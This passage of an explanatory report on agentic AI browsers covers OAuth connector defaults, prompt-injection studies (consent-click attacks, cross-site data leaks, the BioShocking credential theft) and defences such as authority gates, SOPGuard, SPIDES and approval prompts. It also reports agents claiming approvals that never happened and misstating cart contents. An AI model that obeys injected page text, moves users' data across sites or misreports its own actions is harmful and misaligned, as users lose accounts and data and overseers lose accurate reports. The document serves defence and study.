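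On ChatGPT Business, apps are on by default, whereas on Enterprise and Edu plans new apps are generally off. Likewise, Google Drive's combined actions for Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides are on for Business and off for Enterprise and Edu until an administrator enables them.

The employee usually makes the connection, but the company that holds the data may also require approval. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT administrator controls which Drive actions are available, while a Google Workspace administrator controls whether Google trusts the ChatGPT app with the necessary scopes. One person may hold both roles at a small firm, but at a large one the Google administrator may have approved the scopes without knowing which actions a colleague would turn on.

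Some actions in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint need consent from an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's system for managing work accounts. The ChatGPT administrator first selects the permissions to request. Microsoft's confirmation screen has no tick boxes, so the Entra administrator can only accept or cancel the whole request. Accepting it doesn't enable any ChatGPT action or connect any employee's account, so the organisation can still limit access at both of those steps.

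An app can also gain abilities after the organisation has approved it. For many apps, administrators can choose to enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. This choice matters most when the original scope was broad. For example, gmail.modify might already cover a new action that files or sends email, and Google would then have no reason to ask for consent again.

### Google's narrower route into Gmail

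Google itself may soon limit outside agents. In November 2026, it made a set of servers for these agents generally available, according to its *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026). The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools, and include user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls.

*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) explains that from 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require tools driven by AI agents to use these servers to reach Gmail and other Workspace services. The generally available Gmail tools can search mail, read threads, create drafts and apply labels, but they cannot send, reply to or forward messages.

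A hijacked agent confined to those tools could draft a damaging email but not send it. Google's code would enforce that limit regardless of the AI vendor's settings. But Google's partners do have access to tools for sending, and large AI companies may well qualify, so ChatGPT may still be able to send email after February.

### What Gemini in Chrome uses automatically

Gemini in Chrome needs no connection to use public information from Google's own services. Private content requires the user's permission.

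| Google service | Used automatically | With the user's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Public information | Personal content, through the "Search services" connection |
| Maps | Public information, if Keep Activity is on | Not listed |
| YouTube | Public information, if Keep Activity is on | Personal content |
| Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Keep and Tasks | Nothing | Personal content |
| Photos | Nothing | Personal content |

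The table draws on Google's Chrome 147 notes, published on 31 March 2026, and its *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience*. The Keep Activity setting saves a user's Gemini history. Google says the wider Gemini app also automatically uses public information from Google Flights and Hotels.

Users connect and disconnect apps in Gemini's settings. Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Keep and Tasks share a single connection called Google Workspace, so turning it on for calendar events appears to include email as well. ChatGPT's connection screen offers more precise control, since users can at least leave out whole Google apps.

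Gemini Spark, a Google agent for longer tasks, can use the browser along with information from connected apps, past chats and websites where the user is logged in. Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark needs to browse on a device, and Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. If the user shuts down the computer, Spark may continue in a remote browser, which stops at sign-in pages until the user takes over.

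### Google's defaults for workplaces

For work accounts, Google has generally turned access on and left administrators to turn it off. Google (2025) announced that the Gemini app's access to Workspace apps would be on by default unless the administrator had already acted on the setting. When the setting is on, Google says, users can let Gemini use their mail and files. Gemini in Chrome depends on the Gemini app service, so this setting probably affects the browser too.

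Turning Gemini off in one service doesn't necessarily protect that service's data. If an administrator disables Gemini's features in Drive, an employee using Gemini in Gmail can still ask it about a Drive file, according to Google. If an administrator turns off Workspace apps in the Gemini app, employees can still open old chats, which keep the information Gemini needed for its original answers.

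In September 2026, Google extended the pattern to other companies' services. Google (2026) confirmed on 15 September that seven connectors were on by default for users with access to Gemini in Workspace:

- Asana
- Atlassian Rovo
- HubSpot
- Intuit Mailchimp
- Intuit QuickBooks
- Monday
- Salesforce

The announcement covers Gemini's side panel in Docs, Sheets and Slides, and Google Chat. It doesn't mention Gemini in Chrome, so it isn't evidence that the browser agent gained these connectors. Employees presumably still have to sign in to Salesforce or QuickBooks before Gemini can read anything there. They can now do this without an administrator approving it first.

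Administrators can turn the connectors off for the organisation, a department or a group, under "Third-Party Connectors" in the Admin console. They should check that setting even if they have already blocked these services elsewhere. API controls are the usual way to restrict outside apps, but Google's *Support access to Workspace Integrations* says they do not restrict these integrations, even for an app marked "Blocked". That guidance apparently predates the change.

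### Connectors that Claude brings into the browser

Connectors already attached to a Claude account work in the Cowork side panel. Anthropic says they behave the same way there as in Cowork on a computer. The user almost certainly doesn't have to grant access again, because the panel runs the same kind of session under the same account.

An old grant can therefore gain a new use. Someone may have connected Gmail to Claude in 2025 to search for receipts in a chat that had no access to their browser. Once the Cowork panel arrives, the same connector is available to an agent that also reads unfamiliar web pages and types into them. The scopes haven't changed, so Google has no reason to show another consent screen. On an Enterprise plan, this can happen when an owner turns on Cowork in the cloud for unrelated reasons.

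Anthropic is more cautious about letting chats control the browser. In ordinary chats in its desktop app, users have to enable control of Chrome from the list of connectors for each conversation. An equally simple rule for the side panel would be to start with every connector off and let users add the ones a task needs.

Claude can also request a login from 1Password when it reaches a sign-in page. The user approves each request with a fingerprint or face scan, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude. This feature was in beta on Macs in late 2026. With 1Password, the user consents when Claude needs the account, whereas a connector relies on earlier consent. However, the login session may last longer than the task.

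### Comet and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In Comet, individual users decide whether to connect Gmail. The CometJacking attack targeted such connected services. Companies that use Comet for Enterprise can deny the agent access to mail.google.com, but this rule applies to a domain and may not affect the connector. An administrator should test the rule on a test account before relying on it to protect email.

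Microsoft already holds the organisation's mail and files, so an employee using Microsoft 365 Copilot doesn't need to connect an Outlook mailbox through a consent screen. Once the organisation assigns the employee a Copilot licence, Copilot can generally use whatever that employee already has permission to open. Administrators typically decide which outside services to add.

This spares employees a decision they may be badly placed to make, but it also removes a natural moment to limit access. If a company has accidentally shared a folder of contracts with all staff, Copilot can find those contracts for any employee who asks. Copilot Cowork can then use the results in a browser task if both the administrator and the employee have turned that on.

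### The starting positions compared

| Product | Private data available at the start | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | None until the user connects an app; low-risk actions then need no prompt | User |
| ChatGPT Business | Apps are on, but accounts that need individual sign-in are not yet connected | User, unless an administrator disables the app |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Selected apps are on in new workspaces; new ones are generally off | Administrator, then user |
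| Gemini in Chrome, personal | None; public information from some Google services is automatic | User |
| Gemini in Workspace | Workspace apps and seven outside connectors are available | User, unless an administrator turns them off |
| Claude, Cowork panel | Any account the user has already connected to Claude | User, possibly long before |
| Comet | Gmail after the user connects it | User |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 content the employee can already open | Administrator |

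Claude's default is the easiest to overlook because the browser agent may gain access without the user doing anything at the time. Google's Workspace defaults affect more of an organisation at once, but employees still have to make some of the connections.

### When the agent clicks "Approve"

OAuth relies on the account holder to read the consent screen and click the button. An agent working in the user's logged-in session can also click it, and the service can't easily distinguish the agent's click from the user's. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, October 2026) reports how often text on a web page could get an agent to click the button.

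Hossen built a test server with separate origins for the page the agent had to read and the service where the user was signed in. The agents used browser-use, an open-source framework, and received pages as text without screenshots. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, or on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The main evaluation consisted of 370 completed runs in June 2026.

The agent received two kinds of task. In one, the user asked for a summary of a page. A two-sentence note on that page presented approving an outside app's access request as a required first step and linked to the consent screen. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish the setup steps in a guide. The note supplied an address for a webhook, through which a service keeps sending news of an account's events to an outside address. Neither note included an instruction to disregard the user's task.

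The server recorded whether the approval or registration actually went through, so the results don't depend on what the agent reported.

| Condition | Runs in which access was granted |
|---|---|
| Malicious note, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Same task, harmless note | 0 of 92 |
| Malicious consent note, with a written rule for Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 10 |
| Malicious note, with a check at the service | 0 of 70 |
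| User explicitly requested the access, with the same check | 73 of 73 |

The consent results are more troubling, because someone who asks for a summary doesn't expect to give an outside app access to an account. The webhook task is more debatable, because the user did delegate the setup and a human assistant might also have copied the address from the guide. Still, the user never chose where the account's billing events would go.

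Under the written rule, only the user's task could authorise access, and page text was untrusted. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With the same rule, only one attack in ten succeeded on another version of the pages, which marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and labelled the parties' roles. The model may have been relying on these clues, which a real attacker would leave out.

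Hossen also tested a consent screen with a warning to review the request before approving it. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the request in all ten undefended runs, although the name of the requested permission contained the word "privileged".

### Limiting access to what the task names

The successful defence, which Hossen calls an authority envelope gate, takes the decision away from the model:

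1. Before the agent opens any page, software works out which access the user's task authorises. For a consent request, that means a particular app and account. For a webhook, it means an exact address.
2. The service receives this list through a channel that web pages cannot change.
3. When the agent asks for access, the service compares the request with the list and rejects anything that isn't on it.

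A request for a summary authorises no access, so its list is empty. If the user asks the agent to connect a named app to a named account, the list contains that pair.

The service refused all 103 attempts to grant the access, but the gate did not make the agents harder to fool. They tried to grant the access in all 70 attacks, and some tried again after a rejection.

If the list contains only the app's name, the gate will let through requests for the wrong account. In one test, the user authorised an app to access one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate stopped it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all eight of its runs.

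In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's final answer still recommended that the user approve the access as a next step. A trusting user might then manually grant the access that the service had refused. In two other runs, the agent reported an approval that hadn't happened. A product that used this gate would need to tell the user about the rejection directly, without relying on the agent's summary.

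### How far the results carry over

All 73 attacks succeeded in Hossen's test, but they might not succeed every time against every commercial browser, because Hossen's agents had no approval prompts, content scanners or automatic review. Anthropic requires explicit permission for granting authorisations in every mode, and OpenAI asks for confirmation before ChatGPT changes account permissions through a site tool. Either step could stop the attack if it appears and the user refuses. The test service also never asked for a password or a second confirmation, which some real services require for sensitive access.

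Results varied with the model and the wording. In smaller tests on the labelled pages, GPT-5.4 granted access in four of ten runs, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in all three. A less direct note in small print worked in four of ten runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and never on GPT-5.4. Each scenario in the main evaluation used a single note, so the perfect success rate comes from two effective notes tested on two models. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer stronger models.

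The gate's perfect record should also be treated with caution, because Hossen's software recognised only two fixed forms of authorised request and treated every other task as authorising nothing. Real users make vaguer requests. "Set up my usual accounting tools" might authorise several connections, and software that interprets it will sometimes wrongly block or allow access. The gate also did not check the scope against the user's task, so an authorised app might still get broader access than the user intended.

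To use this design with Gmail, Google would have to know that an agent was controlling the session and receive the task's list from the agent's vendor. A company that runs both the agent and the service could introduce the design sooner.

Organisations can already get part of the benefit by letting only approved apps receive OAuth access to their Google or Microsoft accounts. An attacker's unapproved app then gets no access, even if an employee or an agent clicks "Approve". This restriction is cruder than Hossen's gate because it doesn't take the task into account. It wouldn't stop an agent from connecting an approved app to the wrong account or registering a webhook in another service's settings.

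## Tests of whether agents keep websites apart

An agent that can use two of a user's accounts can carry data from one to the other. In the fullest independent comparison of how browsers handle this, Roesner and Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington ran the same tests on seven products in late January and early February 2026.

### Pages about Alice's animals

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages on two domains. An outer page said that a fictional Alice likes cats, and a frame inside it, from the other domain, said she likes horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An agent that answered "cats and horses" had read the frame.

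Other pages hid a fact in an invisible element, or showed pigs instead of cows if the browser sent a particular cookie. Every agent reported the version shown with the cookie, so all of them saw pages as the user would. To test form fields, the researchers typed one word into an ordinary text box and another into a password box, then asked the agent to read them back.

The researchers recorded that an agent could do something if it succeeded once. After a failure, they tried at least three more times in new chats. A "yes" in their results is therefore firm, but a "no" may mean only that the agent declined the few times they tried.

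The researchers used each product's default model but changed two permission settings from their defaults at the time. They ran Atlas's agent mode with the user's logins switched on and Claude's extension in "Act without asking". They don't report loosening permissions in the other browsers.

### What each agent could read

| Product tested | Frame from another site | Tab from another site | Password shown as dots | Typed into a page on request |
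|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | If the user added it | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | If the user added it | No | Yes, once auto browse arrived |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas without agent mode | No | Only through earlier chats | No | Only by switching to agent mode |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
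| Leo in Brave | No | If the user added it | No | No |
| Firefox's sidebar chatbot | No | No | No | No |

The four agents that read frames did so regardless of which site the frames came from. Gemini was one of them, even though Google designed its origin sets to prevent the agent from reading frames from unrelated sites. This result is consistent with Parker's statement that the first release left out the read-only set.

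The products that did not read frames ignored even those from the same site, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. When the user clicked "Summarize page" in Firefox, the browser wrote a prompt and displayed it in the chat. The prompt contained the outer page's text and did not mention any frame. The model therefore never received the frames' text, and an injected instruction could not have made it reveal that text. The restriction in ordinary Atlas seemed less reliable, since early trials sometimes included a frame's contents and later ones did not.

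Copilot in Edge seemed unaware of frames, but its weakness was that it could read tabs from different sites without the user adding them, which no other product did.

Chats could also mix information from different sites. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet about Alice's tastes, and it listed seven animals from earlier pages on both domains. Atlas and Gemini combined past chats in a similar way.

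### What the agents would do for a web page

Roesner and Kohlbrenner next asked each agent to take whatever actions a page specified. The page contained plain instructions to fill in two boxes. Atlas in agent mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to act on instructions in web content.

This is an odd test of injection because the user had told the agent to obey the page, which Atlas could reasonably have treated as permission. The other three agents' refusals show that they had some training or instruction against following page text, but the test doesn't show how well that would withstand a more careful attacker.

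Unlike the other agents, Claude could run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside a frame from another site. This code can change anything on the page, so an attacker who controlled Claude would not be limited to the buttons and boxes that the site provides.

### One working attack, and three products that might allow it

The researchers demonstrated data theft from start to finish on Atlas. The user had to open a page containing a frame from another site and ask for a summary. In agent mode, Atlas read both the page and the frame, followed an instruction on the page and typed the summary into a form that submitted itself, which sent text from one site to the other.

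In one version of the attack, the outer page took text from the frame, and in the other, the frame took text from the outer page. The second is more worrying in practice because most sites with private data refuse to appear inside other sites' frames, but many of them display frames supplied by advertisers.

The researchers found that Gemini, Claude and Comet could each read across sites and type into pages, so a successful injection could have used any of them in the same way. The researchers found no injection that worked on these three agents, but they did not try hard to find one because they were studying what happens after an injection succeeds.

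The same four products also met the preconditions for forged actions, in which one site gets the agent to do something on another. The researchers demonstrated part of such an attack with Claude. A frame contained instructions to alter the outer page. Claude asked the user whether to follow them and, after the user said yes, ran JavaScript that altered the page. It asked even though the extension was in "Act without asking" mode, which suggests that the question came from the model itself.

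Chat memory allows a subtler attack that needs no injected instruction. A user might visit a fake bank site that displays a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent at the time, but weeks later it might retrieve only the number from memory and offer it as the bank's. The researchers did not carry out this attack, but they saw Atlas confuse which facts had come from which tab, and the attack would exploit that kind of error.

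### The ranking and the vendors' replies

On their project page, last updated on 15 April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude in Chrome because it can inject JavaScript. They place Atlas, Comet and Gemini next because their power makes them riskier, followed by the more limited Brave, Edge and Firefox. The paper goes further and recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

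The ranking mainly reflects how much damage an attacker could do after taking control of the agent, and does not measure how often that happens. Claude ranks worst even though it refused the page's instructions and Atlas followed them. Someone choosing a browser needs to know both how much damage an attack could do and how often attacks succeed, but this study provides good evidence only about the damage.

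The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, though a later University of Washington news article says Perplexity also declined the report. Microsoft helped fund the research through gifts, which readers may want to consider because Edge is among the safer products.

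OpenAI's reason makes sense for sorting bug reports. The attack on Atlas used a simplified injection, and a company that accepted every hypothetical attack would have no time for real ones. But it's a poor reason to leave the underlying design alone. OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection would remain a problem, and if some injections will always succeed, it matters a great deal what the agent can reach when one does. In January 2026, Trail of Bits recommended that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. The vendors affected by its exploits were similarly reluctant and declined coordinated disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name their products.

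### How much of the comparison still applies

Most of these products have changed considerably since February.

| Product | Settings in the test | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Agent mode with logins on, not the default | Closed in August 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome | "Act without asking", not the default | Automatic review is now the default in the Cowork panel |
| Gemini in Chrome | Default model; auto browse had just launched | Auto browse reaches more subscribers; no announced read-only set |
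| Comet | No changed permissions reported | Stricter prompts and optional site blocking from February 2026 |
| Edge | Copilot could not act on pages | Browse with Copilot can click and type |
| Brave | Leo, which only reads pages | A separate agent acts in an isolated profile |
| Firefox | Sidebar chatbot, using Claude | Smart Window can read added tabs and fill in forms |

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* (2026) advised former users to test ChatGPT's desktop app and Chrome extension before relying on them. Testing also makes sense for security, because the Atlas results may not apply to products with different prompts and login arrangements.

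The favourable results for Edge and Firefox are outdated. Both did well largely because their assistants could not write on web pages, and both vendors now offer a feature that can. Brave is in a stronger position because its new agent starts without the user's logins.

### Measuring how often data crosses

Roesner and Kohlbrenner established what agents could do, but not how often an attack would succeed. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the success rate in June 2026 with a benchmark called SOPBench.

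They call the page that data comes from the "source" and the page it might end up on the "sink". Under their definition, an agent violates the same-origin policy if it moves data from a source to a sink with a different origin without the user's authorisation.

In a typical test, similar to the earlier example of a bank and a forum, the user asks the agent to check an insurance claim and then to post an ordinary comment in a Reddit thread. An attacker has planted text in the thread to get the agent to include details of the claim in its comment.

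Wang and colleagues paired ten kinds of source, including banks, email and pharmacies, with five sinks (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), which gave 50 combinations. To avoid exposing anyone's data, they had GPT-5.4 create imitation pages, and added a few saved copies of real ones. They counted a violation only if the data written to the sink exactly matched what the attacker wanted, so partial leaks did not count.

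They tested three open-source agents up to 100 times per combination. Comet and Atlas required someone to operate them by hand, so each got only three runs per combination. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| Browser | Model | Leaks to Google Forms | Leaks to the other four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 runs | 70 of 120 runs |
| Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 runs | 64 of 120 runs |
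| Comet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 runs | 70 of 120 runs |

Comet's results were similar overall with GPT-5.4. Three runs are too few to say much about any one pair of sites, but 150 runs per browser and model are enough to show that the problem was common.

Google Forms was probably the worst sink because an attacker controls everything on their own form, but only a post or comment on Reddit. A form is also supposed to collect information, so a question about the user's account looks much less strange there than in a discussion thread.

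These rates are far higher than Anthropic's figures for Claude in Chrome, but the two aren't comparable. In the benchmark, the private data is already in the agent's history and the agent's task already includes writing on the attacker's page, so the attacker can skip two of the hardest steps. Wang and colleagues name the models they used in Comet and Atlas but not the permission settings, so it's unclear whether the browsers showed approval prompts and the testers accepted them. They did not test Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome or Edge.

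Injections worked more often when a second model rewrote them using feedback from earlier attempts. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, running on GPT-5.4, handwritten injections on Reddit pages worked in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the source, while rewritten ones worked in 31% to 73%. Comet and Atlas were tested only with handwritten injections, so a persistent attacker might have done better against them too.

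### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS on their example of a leak with no attacker, in which the user asks for a written summary of a page that contains a frame from another site. The agent copied the frame's data into the outer page every time.

That result depends on a private page that allows framing, and someone who asks for a summary of the whole page has arguably asked for the frame's contents too. When the user visited the two sites one after the other, with no injection, the researchers saw no leaks. Ordinary use of an agent on several sites therefore seems much safer than that result suggests, as long as none of the sites is hostile.

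Starting a new chat before visiting a public site should help, as it does with tabs shared in Chrome. But it may not be enough in a product that carries memories from one chat to another, as Comet did in February.

### BioShocking: fetching the data during the attack

In SOPBench, the agent has already seen the private data. LayerX demonstrated an attack, BioShocking, in which the agent retrieves the data itself. The attack worked on Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

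The attack works only if the user is signed in to a valuable account, in this case one with access to an employer's code repository on GitHub, and asks the agent to play a game on the attacker's page. The page leads the agent to accept that normal rules do not apply. It then redirects the agent to the repository, where the agent copies login credentials from a file and hands them over as a move in the game. None of the six agents treated this as a breach of its rules.

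The credentials were harmless test data, as SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* also notes. LayerX showed that the attack was possible on each product. It gives no success rates, product versions or permission settings, so its work does not establish how reliable the attack was or whether it worked with default settings.

Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported LayerX's findings on 24 June 2026, but LayerX had told most of the vendors about them eight months earlier, according to its disclosure table.

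| Product | LayerX reported it | Vendor's response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a patch, which failed |

LayerX tested Comet before Perplexity introduced its approval prompts in November 2025, and Atlas within about a week of its launch. It tested Claude's extension before Anthropic made automatic review a default. That review might well detect that solving a puzzle does not require visiting a private repository. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the current versions.

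LayerX wants browsers to require confirmation before an agent reads anything in a logged-in account. This would have interrupted the attack at the repository, before the agent had anything to leak. It would also interrupt much legitimate work, because agents read far more often than they send.

### SOPGuard: checking data before the agent writes it

Wang and colleagues propose a check at the other end, when the agent is about to write. Their system, SOPGuard, adds a record of where each piece of data came from:

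1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with that page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from what it has read, such as a summary or an average, the model works out which earlier data it used. The new text inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

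The second step is the difficult one. Asking the model for the labels is more precise than the simpler design of labeling everything with every site in the history, which would raise an alarm whenever the agent had visited more than one site. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the inferred labels overlapped with the correct ones by at least 95.5% on average, even when the data came from ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

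Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, and violations on their benchmark fell to zero. The effect on completed tasks was too small to detect. With GPT-5.4, the scores were:

| Test set | BrowserOS | BrowserOS with SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 0.328 | 0.324 |
| WebArena-Infinity Hard | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| REAL | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| Harmless SOPBench tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Tasks took 2% to 6% longer with SOPGuard. It also needs extra calls to the model, which cost money, but Wang and colleagues don't say how much.

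Each score comes from five runs, which are enough to rule out a large loss but may be too few to detect a small one. The scores also don't measure how annoying the interruptions are. If a user asks the agent to copy order details from a shop into a message to a friend, SOPGuard will prompt the user about the transfer even though they requested it. Someone who often moves data between sites would see many of these prompts.

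SOPGuard's labels also depend on a model, which an attacker can try to fool. Wang and colleagues tested injections designed to make the model mislabel data as coming from the attacker's own page. Handwritten injections barely worked, and optimised ones raised the violation rate slightly, after many more attempts. The researchers expect that stronger attacks are possible.

Detecting the malicious text instead worked much less well. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on the five kinds of sink, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WARD missed at most 2% of malicious pages but flagged 26% to 47% of clean ones. BrowseSafe, an earlier detector from a team that included Perplexity's security lead, missed 41% to 64% of malicious pages.

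### Attacks that stay on one site

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the same-origin policy is the wrong goal because it would hinder legitimate tasks, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops into one document. It would also miss attacks within a single site, such as posting a customer's account details in a public review. Villa and Tan call planting hostile text on an otherwise trustworthy site "cross-site prompting", after cross-site scripting, an older attack that plants a malicious script instead.

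Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites, with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks, to test defences against both kinds of attack. Twenty-two of the harmless tasks required moving data between sites, which SOPBench does not test. Between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

This figure rests on a worst-case assumption that the attacker chooses the model's output as soon as any untrusted text reaches it. Real models resist many injections, so real attacks would succeed less often. Some of the attacks also stayed on one site, which SOPGuard was not designed to prevent. The test is still useful because it measures what the surrounding software can guarantee without relying on the model to resist injections.

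The researchers' own system, SPIDES, blocked every attack and completed 67% to 86% of the harmless tasks. It controls access to parts of a page instead of whole sites. On a shop's product page, for example, the operator would label the price as trustworthy, customer reviews as untrusted and the saved card number as private. SPIDES would then show the agent the price but replace the reviews and card number with placeholders.

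The agent can send a placeholder's contents to a second model that has no tools, for example to summarise the reviews. It can also read the contents itself, but SPIDES then restricts what it may do. After reading an untrusted review, it needs the user's approval to buy anything. After reading the card number, it needs approval to send data to any site the label does not permit. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so they hold even if an attacker has fooled the model.

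Getting website operators to add the labels is difficult, because hardly any site has a reason to at present. Villa and Tan think that labelling by hand will not scale to the web, so their own system works out the labels automatically. SPIDES reduces the work by letting one label cover a whole section of a page, but it still depends on operators labelling correctly. If a user lists a shop as trusted and the shop has not labelled its reviews, SPIDES treats the reviews as trustworthy and the card number as public. A shop that adds no labels therefore gets little protection.

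## Tests of approval prompts and automatic review

SOPGuard and SPIDES both leave it to the user to approve or refuse some transfers or purchases. This protects users only if they refuse the harmful ones.

One view is that a person must approve any consequential action. OpenAI built Operator, an earlier agent that used the web, largely on this principle. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator asked before taking actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks entirely. The opposing view is that frequent prompts train people to click yes, so a reviewing model protects them better. Anthropic took this view in August 2026, when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in Claude's Cowork panel in Chrome. An October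 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps.

### What the user knows, and what the user does

The main argument for asking people is that they know things an automatic reviewer doesn't. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The test's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this, and the reviewing model approved the deletion of somebody else's. A more capable reviewer would have had the same problem. Of 143 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The user could have spotted those 132, at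 least in principle.

People are also harder to practise on than a model, which an attacker can test in advance, as Zenity did with Comet.

The case for automatic review is that few users check prompts carefully, and many would realistically have no review without it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off.

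Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. A test of whether people read the prompts has to include a dangerous command.

### Lessons from browser warnings

Browsers have shown security warnings for decades, and these warnings work better than their reputation suggests. In spring 2013, Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about faulty security certificates, but only 23.2% of malware warnings and 18.0% of phishing warnings. The rates in Firefox were 33.0%, 7.2% and 9.1%. Users therefore heeded most malware and phishing warnings. The gap between the two browsers suggests that presentation matters, though their users may also have differed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also concludes from this research that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

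Warnings become less effective when people see them repeatedly. In a three-week experiment, 102 students installed Android apps on their own phones, with instructions to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording audio at any time. The share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warning kept changing in appearance.

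Those students saw about five warnings a day. An agent that asks before every action can exceed that in one task, so the decline could well be faster. Malware warnings are also rare and alarming, while most approval prompts concern something the user has just requested, so people probably click through an agent's prompts more often than the 2013 click-through rates.

### People supervising agents on the web

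Studies of people watching a browser agent find that supervision helps, but less than the supervisors believe. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used websites designed to manipulate them, for instance through pre-selected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to be manipulated when supervising an agent than when browsing alone. But they noticed fewer manipulative designs, because they followed the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Some missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser.

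*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that lets users edit its plan, approve important actions and take over the browser. In the first study, participants working with the agent got the price of aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts, despite these controls. One participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the cart when there were two.

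The researchers then designed a clearer display of the agent's work. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people is a small sample, and the participants in the first study all worked for a large technology firm. These studies also tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes, and an attacker would try harder to hide harmful actions.

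*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval with automatic review on everyday tasks. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The user's instructions required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven exceeded them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

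- **Approving every action.** This group saw 18 prompts each and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions.
- **Automatic review.** A model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions.
- **Rules written in advance.** Users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group, after statistical adjustment.

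In the second result, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved nearly half of them. They were no stricter with ten prompts to read than with 18. If the model had blocked all ten actions it referred, it would have stopped every unrequested one, along with three that the user needed.

Some of the approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy with. If that action is excluded, the first two groups blocked about 68% and 60% of the rest. The rule-writers mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up.

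Yan's results are evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically make people more careful. The study was a weak test of fatigue, because the session lasted about 11 minutes and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. In ordinary use, a harmful action might come after hundreds of harmless ones.

### Dangerous commands among the harmless ones

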